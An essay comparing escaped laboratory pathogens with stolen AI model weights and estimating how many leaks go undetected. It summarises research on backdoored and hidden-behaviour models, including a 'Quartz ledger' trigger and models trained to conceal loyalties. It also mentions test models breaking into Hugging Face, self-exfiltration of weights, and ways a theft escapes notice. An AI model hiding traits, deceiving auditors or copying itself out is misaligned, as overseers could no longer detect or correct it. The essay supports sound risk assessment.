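# Why Copied AI Models Leave Fewer Traces Than Escaped Pathogens, and How to Estimate the Leaks Nobody Saw

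## What counts as a leak, and what counts as a trace?

A leak occurs when a controlled artifact passes out of its holder's control without permission. The artifact may be a pathogen, as when a laboratory worker catches the virus she is studying and takes it home, or the file that holds a trained AI model. A trace is any observable effect of a leak from which someone could learn that it happened, such as a fever or a server log entry that records a large transfer in the middle of the night. People who assess the risks of such research usually want to know how many leaks occur per laboratory or company per year, but they have to estimate this from the leaks that someone discovered through a trace. Escaped pathogens and copied model files leave quite different traces, so similar counts of discovered leaks can reflect very different numbers of actual leaks.

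### What there is to steal

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints, so a company has many files to guard, including some from before the safety training.

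Anyone who has the file of a model's weights needs only two other things to run the model, according to a report on protecting weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024). One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The thief doesn't have to train the model, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The copy runs on the thief's own machines, so the developer can't see the questions or cut off access.

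A deliberately misaligned research model is a model that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study that trait. They also call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses "model organism" more broadly, for any language model that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show a specific behaviour. Its examples are medical models with planted biases about a patient's sex, age or race.

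Other examples are closer to what worries people about AI. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already published. Each variant has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained the behaviour into each variant, then trained the variant not to admit to it. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access and ten guesses named the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. Someone who came across a stray copy of such a model might well talk to it at length without learning what it was.

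These models can also be easier to steal than the ones security teams usually have in mind. RAND treats size as a partial defence, since the weights of the most capable models take up terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to spot. But Sheshadri and colleagues built their behaviours as adapters, small sets of extra weights that work on top of an unchanged original model. If the original is public, a thief needs only the adapter. Even the full Llama model, with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, is about 140 gigabytes.

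People compare these models with the pathogens that biologists alter in gain-of-function research, which increases an agent's ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Biologists do this to anticipate how a virus may evolve and to design vaccines, as Mary Van Beusekom explains in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The United States Government (2026) nevertheless barred federal funding in July for the part of this work that it defines as dangerous, because it judged that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. In both fields, researchers deliberately make something more dangerous for protective reasons and then have to contain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the comparison explicitly and calls for strict safety procedures in both. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 proposal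 from Anthropic researchers that gave the AI work its name, acknowledges that the agenda means building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". *Three types of model organism*, a short online essay, limits the comparison to models in which researchers try hard to build the very AI they fear. The comparison is loose in one respect: gain-of-function work makes a pathogen more capable, while the 2023 proposal expected fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour without adding much capability. Still, anyone weighing the benefits of either kind of research against the harm of an escape needs a leak rate for that field, and a rate based on known leaks will be too low if many go unnoticed.

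### Four events that people call leaks

A leak of weights is the unauthorised copying of a model's file. In news stories and policy debates, people confuse this with three other events: the owner publishing the file, a running model acting outside its test environment, and someone imitating a model by using its answers.

The person who copies the file may be an outside hacker, an employee, or a research partner who received it under conditions and passed it on. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would also count as a leak, because what matters is where the file ends up and whether the holder allowed it. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

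Publication can have much the same consequences as a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards on published models are relatively easy to remove. But the holder publishes a model openly and by choice, so there is no hidden number of publications to estimate. A published model also can no longer leak, because there is no point in guarding particular copies of it. This matters especially for the research models, since Wang and colleagues put their medical checkpoints online and Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of theirs. Only unpublished models could still leak, and outsiders have no list of them.

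A running model can also act outside its test environment while its weights stay where they were. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), the former New York City politician Joe Borelli wrote that AI had already had "its own version of 'lab leaks'". His main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This was a serious security failure, but he doesn't describe any copy of the weights leaving OpenAI. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own machines, but not a stolen copy. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* discusses the risks of public release and of a model breaking out of its datacenter, but not the risk of a person copying the weights.

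Distillation, finally, means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to train their own models. Claude's weights never changed hands. Distillation also leaves different traces than weight theft does. A thief who holds the weights never has to contact the developer again, but every one of these exchanges went through systems that Anthropic could observe, and the company identified the laboratories partly from network addresses and request metadata.

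RAND uses a broader definition that includes "mimicry" of the weights alongside theft and copying. That is reasonable for a security team protecting an investment. It works badly for a count, partly because imitation has no natural unit (the Anthropic case could be one event, three, or 24,000) and partly because the chance of catching an imitator is a poor guide to the chance of catching a thief. Publications and break-ins by running models are poor guides too. They are mostly conspicuous, so including them makes leaks of weights look easier to detect than they are.

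*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, which also need sorting because not all of them are leaks. Rhodesia's use of anthrax in the late 1970s was not a leak, because the holder released it deliberately. The anthrax letters of 2001 did involve a leak, because the sender had misappropriated the material from a research laboratory. A researcher's infection counts as a leak because the pathogen can then leave the building in the researcher's body. A needlestick during Ebola work at Fort Detrick in 2004 infected nobody and is better described as a near miss.

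### From the event to the count

A leak appears in statistics only after five steps. It leaves a trace, someone notices the trace, someone links the trace to its source, someone who knows about the leak discloses it, and whoever compiles the statistics finds the disclosure and includes the leak.

The records that Manheim and Lewis gathered show how leaks can go undetected or untraced. In one entry from 2002, a researcher infected with West Nile virus had only mild symptoms. The infection is listed as a seroconversion, meaning that a test found antibodies afterwards, a trace that only a blood test could find. The H1N1 influenza of 1977–78 was easy to detect because it infected millions of people, but the list gives its location only as "global" and the type of programme behind it as "unclear".

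Workers may keep an accident quiet because they expect blame, laboratories because they could lose funding, and governments because they want to protect their reputations. Many accidents are reported to the authorities through the proper channels but never become public. Compilers also miss accidents that do become public. Manheim and Lewis compared their list of 71 publicly known events with a 2019 review of papers in PubMed, the medical database, and found that the review had picked up only three, or about 4%. The comparison is rough, since a search of medical papers would not find everything in newspapers and government files, but it shows how much a count depends on where the compiler looks.

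The detection probability, written *p*, is the chance that the person counting knows, by the date of the count, of a leak that happened. It is the product of the chances at the five steps, each of them conditional on the leak having come through the step before (the vertical bar means "given"):

*p* = P(trace | leak) × P(noticed | trace) × P(linked | noticed) × P(disclosed | linked) × P(counted | disclosed)

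The numbers in the table are invented, starting with the assumption that half of all leaks leave a trace. We also assume that the compiler misses no disclosed case.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Leaks remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The leak leaves a trace | 0.5 | 50 |
| Someone notices the trace | 0.6 | 30 |
| Someone links it to its source | 0.8 | 24 |
| Someone discloses it | 0.5 | 12 |
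| The compiler counts it | 1 | 12 |

So *p* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. Each step is at least 50% likely, but 88 leaks in 100 are hidden leaks, which happened but are missing from the count.

The product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. If people noticed every trace, *p* would rise from 0.12 to 0.20. If every step after the first worked perfectly, *p* would still be only 0.5, because half of the leaks left no trace. Disclosure laws and more diligent compilers can only help with leaks that left a trace. Monitoring is a partial exception, because a developer who starts keeping logs creates traces that would not otherwise exist.

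The chance that someone notices a trace depends on which kinds of leak left the traces. Suppose there are 100 leaks, 50 loud and 50 quiet. A loud leak has a 90% chance of leaving a trace, and someone notices that trace 90% of the time. For a quiet leak, the chances are 10% and 30%. Half of all the leaks then leave a trace, as in the table, and people notice 42 of them. Simply averaging the two chances of notice gives 0.6, or 30 noticed leaks, which is too low because 45 of the 50 leaks that left traces were loud. About 96% of the noticed leaks are loud, compared with half of all leaks, so anyone who studies known leaks to find out what leaks are like will learn mostly about the loud kind.

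The value of *p* for a given kind of leak also depends on who is counting and when. A developer that finds an unauthorised transfer in its own logs has noticed the leak and linked it to its source at once, without any public disclosure. If the developer did all the noticing and linking in the table, its *p* would be 0.24, twice the public's. Time matters because old leaks keep surfacing. Manheim and Lewis observe that the great majority of known pathogen incidents became known only in retrospect, often because another party revealed them, and they expect more to emerge as governments declassify records. An accident from 1979 has had decades to get through the five steps. Leaks of valuable AI models are nearly all recent, so even if they were as easy to detect as pathogen escapes, fewer would be on record by now.

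## How do escaped pathogens come to light, and how many are missed?

An escaped pathogen usually comes to light because somebody falls ill, often without anyone having noticed an accident. In Canada, licensed laboratories must report such cases to the government. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine confirmed infections that people caught through laboratory work. In five of the nine, the laboratory learned of the exposure only after the worker became ill. Investigators then used the pathogen's incubation period to count back from the illness and look for what had gone wrong.

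Illness is a convenient trace because it appears without any monitoring. But some infections cause no illness, and an escape is then detectable only if someone thinks to do a blood test, a stock count or a genetic comparison.

### Sick workers and clusters of cases

*Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* (Bang, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes a South Korean researcher who injected a mouse with concentrated live Zika virus and later drew its blood. He wore gloves, a mask and a lab coat, and he recalled no cut or splash. A week later he had chills and aching joints, then a rash. On day 13 a hospital found the virus in his urine, though no longer in his blood plasma, and by day 28 his urine was clear too. Most people who catch Zika have mild symptoms or none. If he had been one of them, nobody would have had a reason to test him, and within a few weeks a urine test would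 have found nothing.

Illness is also poor evidence of a laboratory escape when the disease is common outside the laboratory. A technician who caught Covid-19 in 2021 might have caught it at work or on the bus. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) mentions a suspected infection from 2019, one of only two incidents in seven years that laboratories rated as major. Investigators never established whether the worker caught it in the laboratory or from an outbreak in the region.

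An escape is more likely to come to light if the pathogen spreads, because each new case is another chance to trace it to the laboratory. Suppose that each infected person has a 10% chance of getting a diagnosis that someone traces to the laboratory. With ten infections, the chance that at least one is traced is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they aren't if doctors blame the whole outbreak on the same wrong source.

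*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes a *Salmonella* outbreak that infected 109 people across 38 American states, mostly students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Some children who lived with them also fell ill. The outbreak averaged fewer than three cases per state, and any one state could easily have blamed food for its cases. Only someone who could see the cases from all the states together could have spotted the cluster.

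The largest escape in their review needed no such pooling. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria after using expired disinfectant. By November 2020, more than 6,000 people had tested positive, and the review gives a total of 10,528. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, so the number reflects the size of the release and the amount of testing afterward.

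### Antibodies

Antibodies can stay in the blood long after the pathogen has gone, so a blood test can find infections that caused no symptoms. Manheim and Lewis report that routine testing of laboratory workers has found a number of people with antibodies but no known accident. They also looked at American government reports on "select agents", the pathogens under the strictest federal control. These reports show one or two infections a year. A growing share of those infections caused no illness and would have stayed unknown without a test.

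*Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States* (Richardson, Elrod and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of blood tests. This bacterium causes melioidosis, a serious disease that is rare in the United States, so hospital laboratories often handle it without knowing, for example when a technician opens a culture plate on an open bench before anyone has identified what is growing on it. Between 2009 and 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested 855 people after such exposures and found antibodies in 105 of them, or 12%. No one is known to have developed melioidosis, although the CDC had no information on the health of 499 of the 855.

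Of the 105 people who tested positive, 91 were already positive at their first test. The protocol calls for that sample on the day of the exposure, which is too early for antibodies to a new infection. Most of the positives therefore probably reflect something older than the recorded accidents and shouldn't be counted as silent infections from them. Possible explanations include an earlier unrecorded exposure, travel to a region where the bacterium lives in the soil, or contact with a related bacterium that triggers the same reaction. Only five people showed the fourfold rise in antibodies that suggests a recent infection.

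False positives are unlikely to explain the whole 12%. None of 90 healthy American blood donors tested positive. A sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of about 3%, but that rate would account for fewer than 30 of the 105 positive results. The rate could be higher among laboratory workers, though, because unlike blood donors they spend their days near related bacteria.

The people tested were also volunteers from events that laboratories had chosen to report. Richardson and colleagues point out that workers who felt ill or thought their risk was high may have been more willing to give blood, which would make 12% too high for exposed workers in general. The figure also can't be applied to workers with no known exposure, because this programme didn't test them.

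Test results also depend on timing. One worker tested negative on 8 May 2009, clearly positive on 22 May and negative again on 19 June, so a single test in early May or late June would have been negative. Another worker still tested positive more than a year after the exposure.

### Gaps in the inventory

A missing vial can reveal a loss before anyone falls ill. Canadian laboratories must report any regulated pathogen that is missing, lost or stolen (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*). But most discrepancies seem to be harmless, so a real theft would have to stand out among them. According to Manheim and Lewis, American laboratories report one or two hundred events a year in which they lose a select agent in transit, misplace it, miscount it or destroy it by accident, and in general these seem to have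 infected nobody. Balbontin and colleagues found a single Canadian report of a theft, from 2019, in which a student had threatened to steal a biological agent but no theft had taken place.

Stock lists also miss some samples. In July 2014, during a laboratory move at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, workers found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. The institution had lost track of them, so a stock count would not have revealed a theft. Labels can be wrong too. In 2004 researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. They discovered that the bacteria were alive when 49 of the mice died.

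Because bacteria multiply, a thief can also take a small sample, grow more from it and leave the original vial in the freezer, much as copying a file leaves the original in place. An inventory that counts vials is poorly suited to catching this kind of theft. Investigators concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had cultured his material from a stolen sample.

### Matching genomes

Once a pathogen has infected someone, its genome may show where it came from. Viruses and bacteria accumulate mutations as they multiply, so strains circulating in the wild diverge over the years, while a frozen strain stays the same. If a patient's virus closely matches a stored strain and differs from those in circulation, a laboratory is the likely source.

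In the Korean Zika case, Bang and colleagues sequenced the virus from the researcher's urine and compared it with 38 known strains. It was 99.27% identical to one of the two strains in his laboratory and 89.09% identical to the other. The closer match is not decisive, because the sequencing recovered only 61.3% of the genome and two reference strains from elsewhere matched equally well. The 0.73% difference also amounts to nearly 50 letters in the recovered part, which is a lot for a virus that had left its vial two weeks earlier. The sequencing device's relatively high error rate may explain many of them.

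So the genome narrowed the origin to a small family of strains, but identifying the source required other evidence. South Korea had never recorded a locally caught case of Zika. Neither the researcher nor his girlfriend had travelled to an affected area, and her tests were negative. The matching strain came from a mosquito caught in Senegal in 1984. The match would have been much weaker evidence in a place where related strains circulate.

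An infection can be easier to link to a laboratory when the strain is an old one. Blacksell and colleagues list polio cases in India in 2002 and 2003 in which the children carried a strain that laboratories keep as a reference. The H1N1 influenza virus of 1977 closely matched strains from about 1950, which has persuaded most researchers that people reintroduced it, although the match doesn't show how. In both cases investigators had an old strain for comparison. If a laboratory never sequenced its stocks, or won't share the sequences, investigators may have nothing to compare with the patient's sample.

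### What the published counts leave out

Researchers usually count laboratory infections by searching for published reports. Blacksell and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed, two collections of biosafety records and the outbreak-reporting service ProMED, in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 reports describing 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They also found 16 accidental escapes, of which 12 got past the laboratory's outer containment. They left out exposures that infected nobody, reports with too little detail, and blood surveys of staff, which could have revealed infections without symptoms.

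Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the count to 2024 and found 712 human cases in 250 reports. A wider search or looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, because the extra years alone would have had to produce more infections than the previous two decades together. Bang and colleagues, whose literature review tried to count much the same thing, found 338 infections for 2011 to 2020 alone, more than Blacksell and colleagues found for a period twice as long. They counted 25 cases of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a severe viral disease, while Blacksell and colleagues counted two.

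Even a perfect search would find only what someone chose to publish. Doctors have far more reason to write up a death, a rare organism or a large outbreak than a technician's week of diarrhoea. Blacksell and colleagues say their results may lean towards severe events and, without a global duty to report, could be "the tip of the iceberg". Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell (2018), in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, add that case reports are a poor way to detect exposure because they depend on someone becoming acutely ill, and few laboratories check for infections without symptoms.

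The geography of the reports also suggests that some infections go unreported. Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and five were in Africa. For the Asia-Pacific, home to almost 60% of the world's population, Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found 27 reports published between 1982 and 2016, and 21 of those came from high-income economies such as Australia, Japan and Taiwan. The location of laboratories explains some of this pattern but is unlikely to explain all of it, since richer countries are also more likely to have strict safety standards and rules on reporting.

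### What a duty to report adds

Canada offers an unusually good comparison because it has required licensed laboratories to report incidents since 2016. From then to 2021, El Jaouhari and colleagues counted 322 incidents, which exposed 668 people and led to the nine infections. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in publications covering 2000 to 2021. If infections were about as frequent before 2016 as after, mandatory reporting revealed roughly twelve times as many per year as publications did. Six of the nine were *Salmonella* or *E. coli* infections, common gut illnesses that researchers would have little reason to publish.

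The duty also produces information about accidents that did no harm. About 1.3% of the exposed people became infected, a figure that nobody could work out from a list of infections alone. And a laboratory that knows about an accident can test the blood of everyone involved. The nine infections divide as follows:

| | Worker fell ill | Antibodies only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory recognised the exposure at the time | 3 | 1 |
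| Laboratory did not recognise it at the time | 5 | 0 |

The table shows no silent infections from unnoticed accidents, but it would be surprising if there had never been any. When nobody has noticed an accident and nobody is ill, nobody orders a blood test, so these infections would almost never be recorded. Among the recognised exposures, there was one silent infection for every three illnesses. The same ratio would add one or two hidden infections to the five in the bottom row, but it is very weak evidence because it rests on a single silent case.

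Later figures also suggest that unnoticed accidents matter. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024 and counted 36 as infected, including suspected cases and people whose only sign of infection was antibodies. The route of exposure was unknown for 31% of the infected and 10% of the others. Some of the infected had probably forgotten the details by the time they fell ill, as the researchers suggest, but others may never have noticed an accident.

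Not everyone reports accidents, even when the law requires it. Tran, Abalos and colleagues say they cannot determine how much goes unreported in Canada. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) describes workplace accidents in Brazil as significantly under-reported, although the law requires reports. Still, compulsory systems seem to catch more than voluntary ones. For 2017 to 2019, the CDC's log of blood tests after *Burkholderia* exposures, which depended on voluntary reports, contained 25 events, while the compulsory federal system recorded 51. According to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), few countries have a system as broad as Canada's. The American and Australian programmes concentrate on the pathogens that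 pose the greatest security risk.

### Estimates of the missing share

Some researchers have asked laboratories directly about unpublished infections. The American microbiologist R. M. Pike collected reports of 3,921 laboratory infections from 1935 to 1974, of which 2,465, or 63%, had been published (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell give 64%). On that evidence, a search of the literature would miss more than a third of the infections that laboratories knew about.

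A Belgian survey suggests a far larger gap. Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous questionnaire covering 2007 to 2012, when only three laboratory infections in Belgium were publicly known. Respondents reported another 74 to 95. If those answers are right, the public record included only 3% or 4% of the total. Between 19 and 26 of the missing cases involved pathogens in the second-highest danger class, including tuberculosis and rabies, while none of the three public cases did.

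The two figures differ so much partly because they describe different workplaces. Pike's cases came mostly from research and animal laboratories, where an infection is more likely to be reported in a journal. Nearly half of the Belgian respondents worked outside research and development, many of them in clinical laboratories that handle ordinary patient samples. Neither figure should be assumed to hold in another country or decade.

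Both are also too high as estimates of *p*, the detection probability. Pike and the Belgian surveyors could count only infections that somebody had recognised and connected to the laboratory, so they mainly measured the chance that a known infection becomes public. Infections that nobody noticed are missing from both the published and the unpublished cases. The true share that reaches the public must therefore be lower, but neither survey shows by how much.

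### Which escapes are hard to miss

An escape is easiest to detect when the pathogen makes people seriously ill, spreads between them and is absent from the surrounding population. SARS met all three conditions after the 2003 epidemic ended. Any new case was alarming, and if the patient worked in a SARS laboratory, there was little doubt about the source. Blacksell and colleagues list 747 people as exposed and 11 as infected in the 2004 Beijing escape, an outbreak that could hardly have stayed hidden for long.

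Detection is less certain when an outbreak lacks one of these properties. The 1977 influenza spread too widely to be overlooked, but influenza was common, and whether the outbreak began as a leak is still disputed. Even deaths can go undisclosed for years. Manheim and Lewis recount that three men died of infections from the American biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick between 1951 and 1964, and that the army acknowledged the deaths only under pressure from Congress, towards the end of the Vietnam War. A later review of medical records found 423 infections in the programme between 1943 and 1969.

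At the other extreme, a worker catches a mild infection from a common organism and passes it to no one. She recovers at home in a few days, her doctor has no reason to order a genome sequence, and nothing is missing from the freezer. Her case is nearly as hard to detect as a stolen model on a private server. The contrast between pathogens and digital copies is therefore one of degree. A pathogen that infects someone has some chance of making them ill, and even a silent infection may leave antibodies that are detectable months later if someone takes a blood sample.

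## Why can a copied model file circulate without anyone noticing?

A copied model file can circulate unnoticed because copying takes nothing from the owner and keeping the copy affects nobody. Whether anyone finds out depends mostly on how well the owner recorded the copying and what the thief does with the copy. Pathogens share some of these properties, and the comparison differs for each property.

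### The original stays in place

In June 2009, a programmer named Sergey Aleynikov spent part of his last day at the investment bank Goldman Sachs uploading its trading software to a server in Germany. The bank still had all of its software the next morning. When the case reached New York's highest court in 2018, the judges reasoned that he could have meant to "appropriate" the code "without intending to deprive Goldman of all possession or use" (quoted in the New York Appellate Digest). Copying an AI model's weights also leaves the originals in place, so a developer that counts its checkpoints after a theft will find none missing.

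A vial count can also miss a theft, because a thief can take a small sample and leave the vial behind. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) advised laboratories to stop counting vials, because the counts give a false sense of security, and to record who has access to each pathogen and when. Nuclear material, unlike a pathogen, does not replicate, so a thief who wants a useful amount has to take enough to leave a shortfall.

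### A stored file does not spread

An escaped virus and a copied model file behave differently once they have left the building. A virus that reaches a living host multiplies whether or not anyone wants it to, and the host may fall ill. In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, where two laboratories were both working with one old strain. *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2008) describes how the escape was discovered. On 3 August, cattle on a farm 4.4 kilometres away showed signs of the disease. Within a day, a partial genome sequence pointed to the laboratories' strain. By the end of September the virus had reached eight farms or holdings.

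A file of model weights can't make its holder ill, and it stays on its disk until someone copies it again. A stolen vial is just as hard to notice while it stays in the thief's freezer. But most known pathogen escapes were accidents in which the pathogen infected a person or an animal, and files have no equivalent accident. If an employee accidentally left a copy of a model on an unprotected server, it would sit there until somebody found it.

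### Exact copies carry no record of their route

Mutations helped the Pirbright investigators roughly trace where the virus had been. In September, five weeks after the August herds were culled, the disease appeared on a farm outside the original surveillance zone. The virus there differed by nine genetic letters, out of about 8,300, from virus taken on the first August farm. In an earlier British outbreak, the virus had gained an average of 4.5 changes as it passed from one farm to the next. Cottam and colleagues therefore predicted that it had passed through undetected infected farms. Field teams then found more infected farms, including one where the disease had been present for at least two weeks and possibly five. The shared mutations also indicated that a second escape from Pirbright, which would have counted as another leak, was extremely unlikely.

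Mutations can also date an escape. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* (Massey, 2024) discusses a poliovirus from a boy in Anhui, China, in 2014, which was 99% identical to a 1950 strain that vaccine makers use. Massey counted only mutations that leave the virus's proteins unchanged and found 0.0645 per site where one could occur. Poliovirus gains about 0.032 such mutations per site each year, which suggests the virus had spread for roughly two years before the boy was sampled. This estimate assumes a steady mutation rate, and it dates the start of the spread, which may be long after the virus left the laboratory.

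Copying a file normally introduces no errors, so the thousandth copy is identical to the first. If two exact copies of a model turn up on two servers, nothing in the weights shows whether they came from one theft or two, or how many people had the file in between. Computers attach dates to files, but the holder can change them. Aleynikov back-dated his copying script to make it look two years old. The weights still give an earliest possible date for the theft, because a thief can't have copied a checkpoint before the developer saved it.

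Further training changes this, since a model retains some effects of everything it has learned. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees of models by fine-tuning three base models on up to seven tasks, one after another. They then measured the probability each model assigned to example answers from each task. A model inherits its parent's improvement on the parent's tasks, so the pattern of improvements indicates which model came from which. Using the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models.

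The method of Ogawa and colleagues gives the order in which the models descended from one another, but no dates. It also requires the investigator to know the training tasks and have access to every model in the tree, and a thief wouldn't provide either. At Pirbright, by contrast, the mutations pointed to farms that were missing from the investigators' list.

### Private use and hidden traits

Using a stolen pathogen as a weapon reveals the theft, as it did with the anthrax letters. But a thief could run a stolen model on their own machines for years, using it to write software, analyse documents or help with research, without outsiders seeing anything suspicious.

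*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short online essay by Banerjee, explains why a government in particular would keep a theft quiet. It might want an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Putting the model online would damage its relations with other countries, and the developer could recognise the model, for example by typing in a secret passphrase that it had trained the model to respond to. Selling access to the public would bring in little money, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Developers would also tighten their security after a known theft, so a thief who hopes to steal again has another reason to keep quiet.

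Other thieves might want publicity. Someone who believes AI models should be free to everyone could post the weights the same day. A thief who sells copies to other governments falls somewhere in between, since each buyer might talk. Banerjee reasons from incentives and offers no cases, but if the reasoning is right, known thefts will over-represent people who wanted to publish. An infected laboratory worker may also have reasons to keep quiet, but can't control whether a fever develops.

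With a deliberately misaligned research model, even the person running the copy may see nothing odd. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and normally ignores wrong suggestions from the user. The researchers also trained it to agree with any suggestion when the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger". With a working trigger of this kind, the model agrees with wrong suggestions almost every time. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would if nobody had tampered with it. A user who only asked questions would have to guess the phrase to find it. The title refers to another method, looking for the trigger in the weights, but a person has to suspect something before trying it.

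A situation, rather than a specific phrase, can trigger a model's hidden behavior. One of the models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) turns inappropriately romantic when the user seems acutely vulnerable and otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant. Asking a model directly may not reveal the behavior either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which direct questioning never uncovered the hidden objective under realistic conditions.

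A model with a hidden trait is a little like a person infected without symptoms, except that a doctor who suspects a particular infection can usually order a standard test. The hidden trait matters mainly when a copy passes to people who don't know where it came from, because the original thief probably knows what the file is and wouldn't report it anyway.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

One of the best-documented silent thefts involved hacking tools, which, like model files, a thief can copy and use in private. Joshua Schulte wrote software at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds tools for breaking into phones and computers. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what he did, based on court documents and trial evidence.

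In March 2016, after a dispute with another developer, managers moved Schulte to a different branch. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he had been taken off. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered administrator rights transferred to another division. They didn't know he had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to break into the backups and copy the entire archive of tools. He then restored the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. From home he sent the copy to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, and by 5 May he had wiped his computer's hard drives.

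The CIA had caught him breaking the rules about access, but it missed the theft, which left all its tools in place and working. It learned of the theft almost a year later, on 7 March 2017, and only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material as Vault 7.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that the thief had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, nearly 190 times the lower figure. The task force couldn't be more precise because nobody monitored what users did on the network and there was no robust way to audit its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, and the centre had no effective controls on removable drives. The task force dated the theft to the spring of 2016, but this too was partly an "educated" assumption.

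The task force also wrote that if the thief had acted for a hostile state and nobody had published the files, as WikiLeaks did, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought a theft of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems, the specialised networks that individual units ran outside the main one, could also go unnoticed. This judgement is hypothetical, but the task force had examined the network for months, and its conclusion reflected badly on its own employer.

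The theft left some traces, since prosecutors could later date it to a single evening. The failure came at the second of the five steps from a leak to a count, because nobody noticed those traces until publication gave investigators a reason to look. Even then, the judge said at Schulte's sentencing in 2024, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024).

The public might never have seen the task force's findings either. Sen. Ron Wyden obtained a redacted version of the report from the Department of Justice after it became evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

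A complete copy of Llama 3.3 70B is about 140 gigabytes, which is smaller than the lowest estimate of what the CIA lost. Yet size may have protected part of the CIA's collection. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to move. This fits RAND's view that size partly protects the very largest models.

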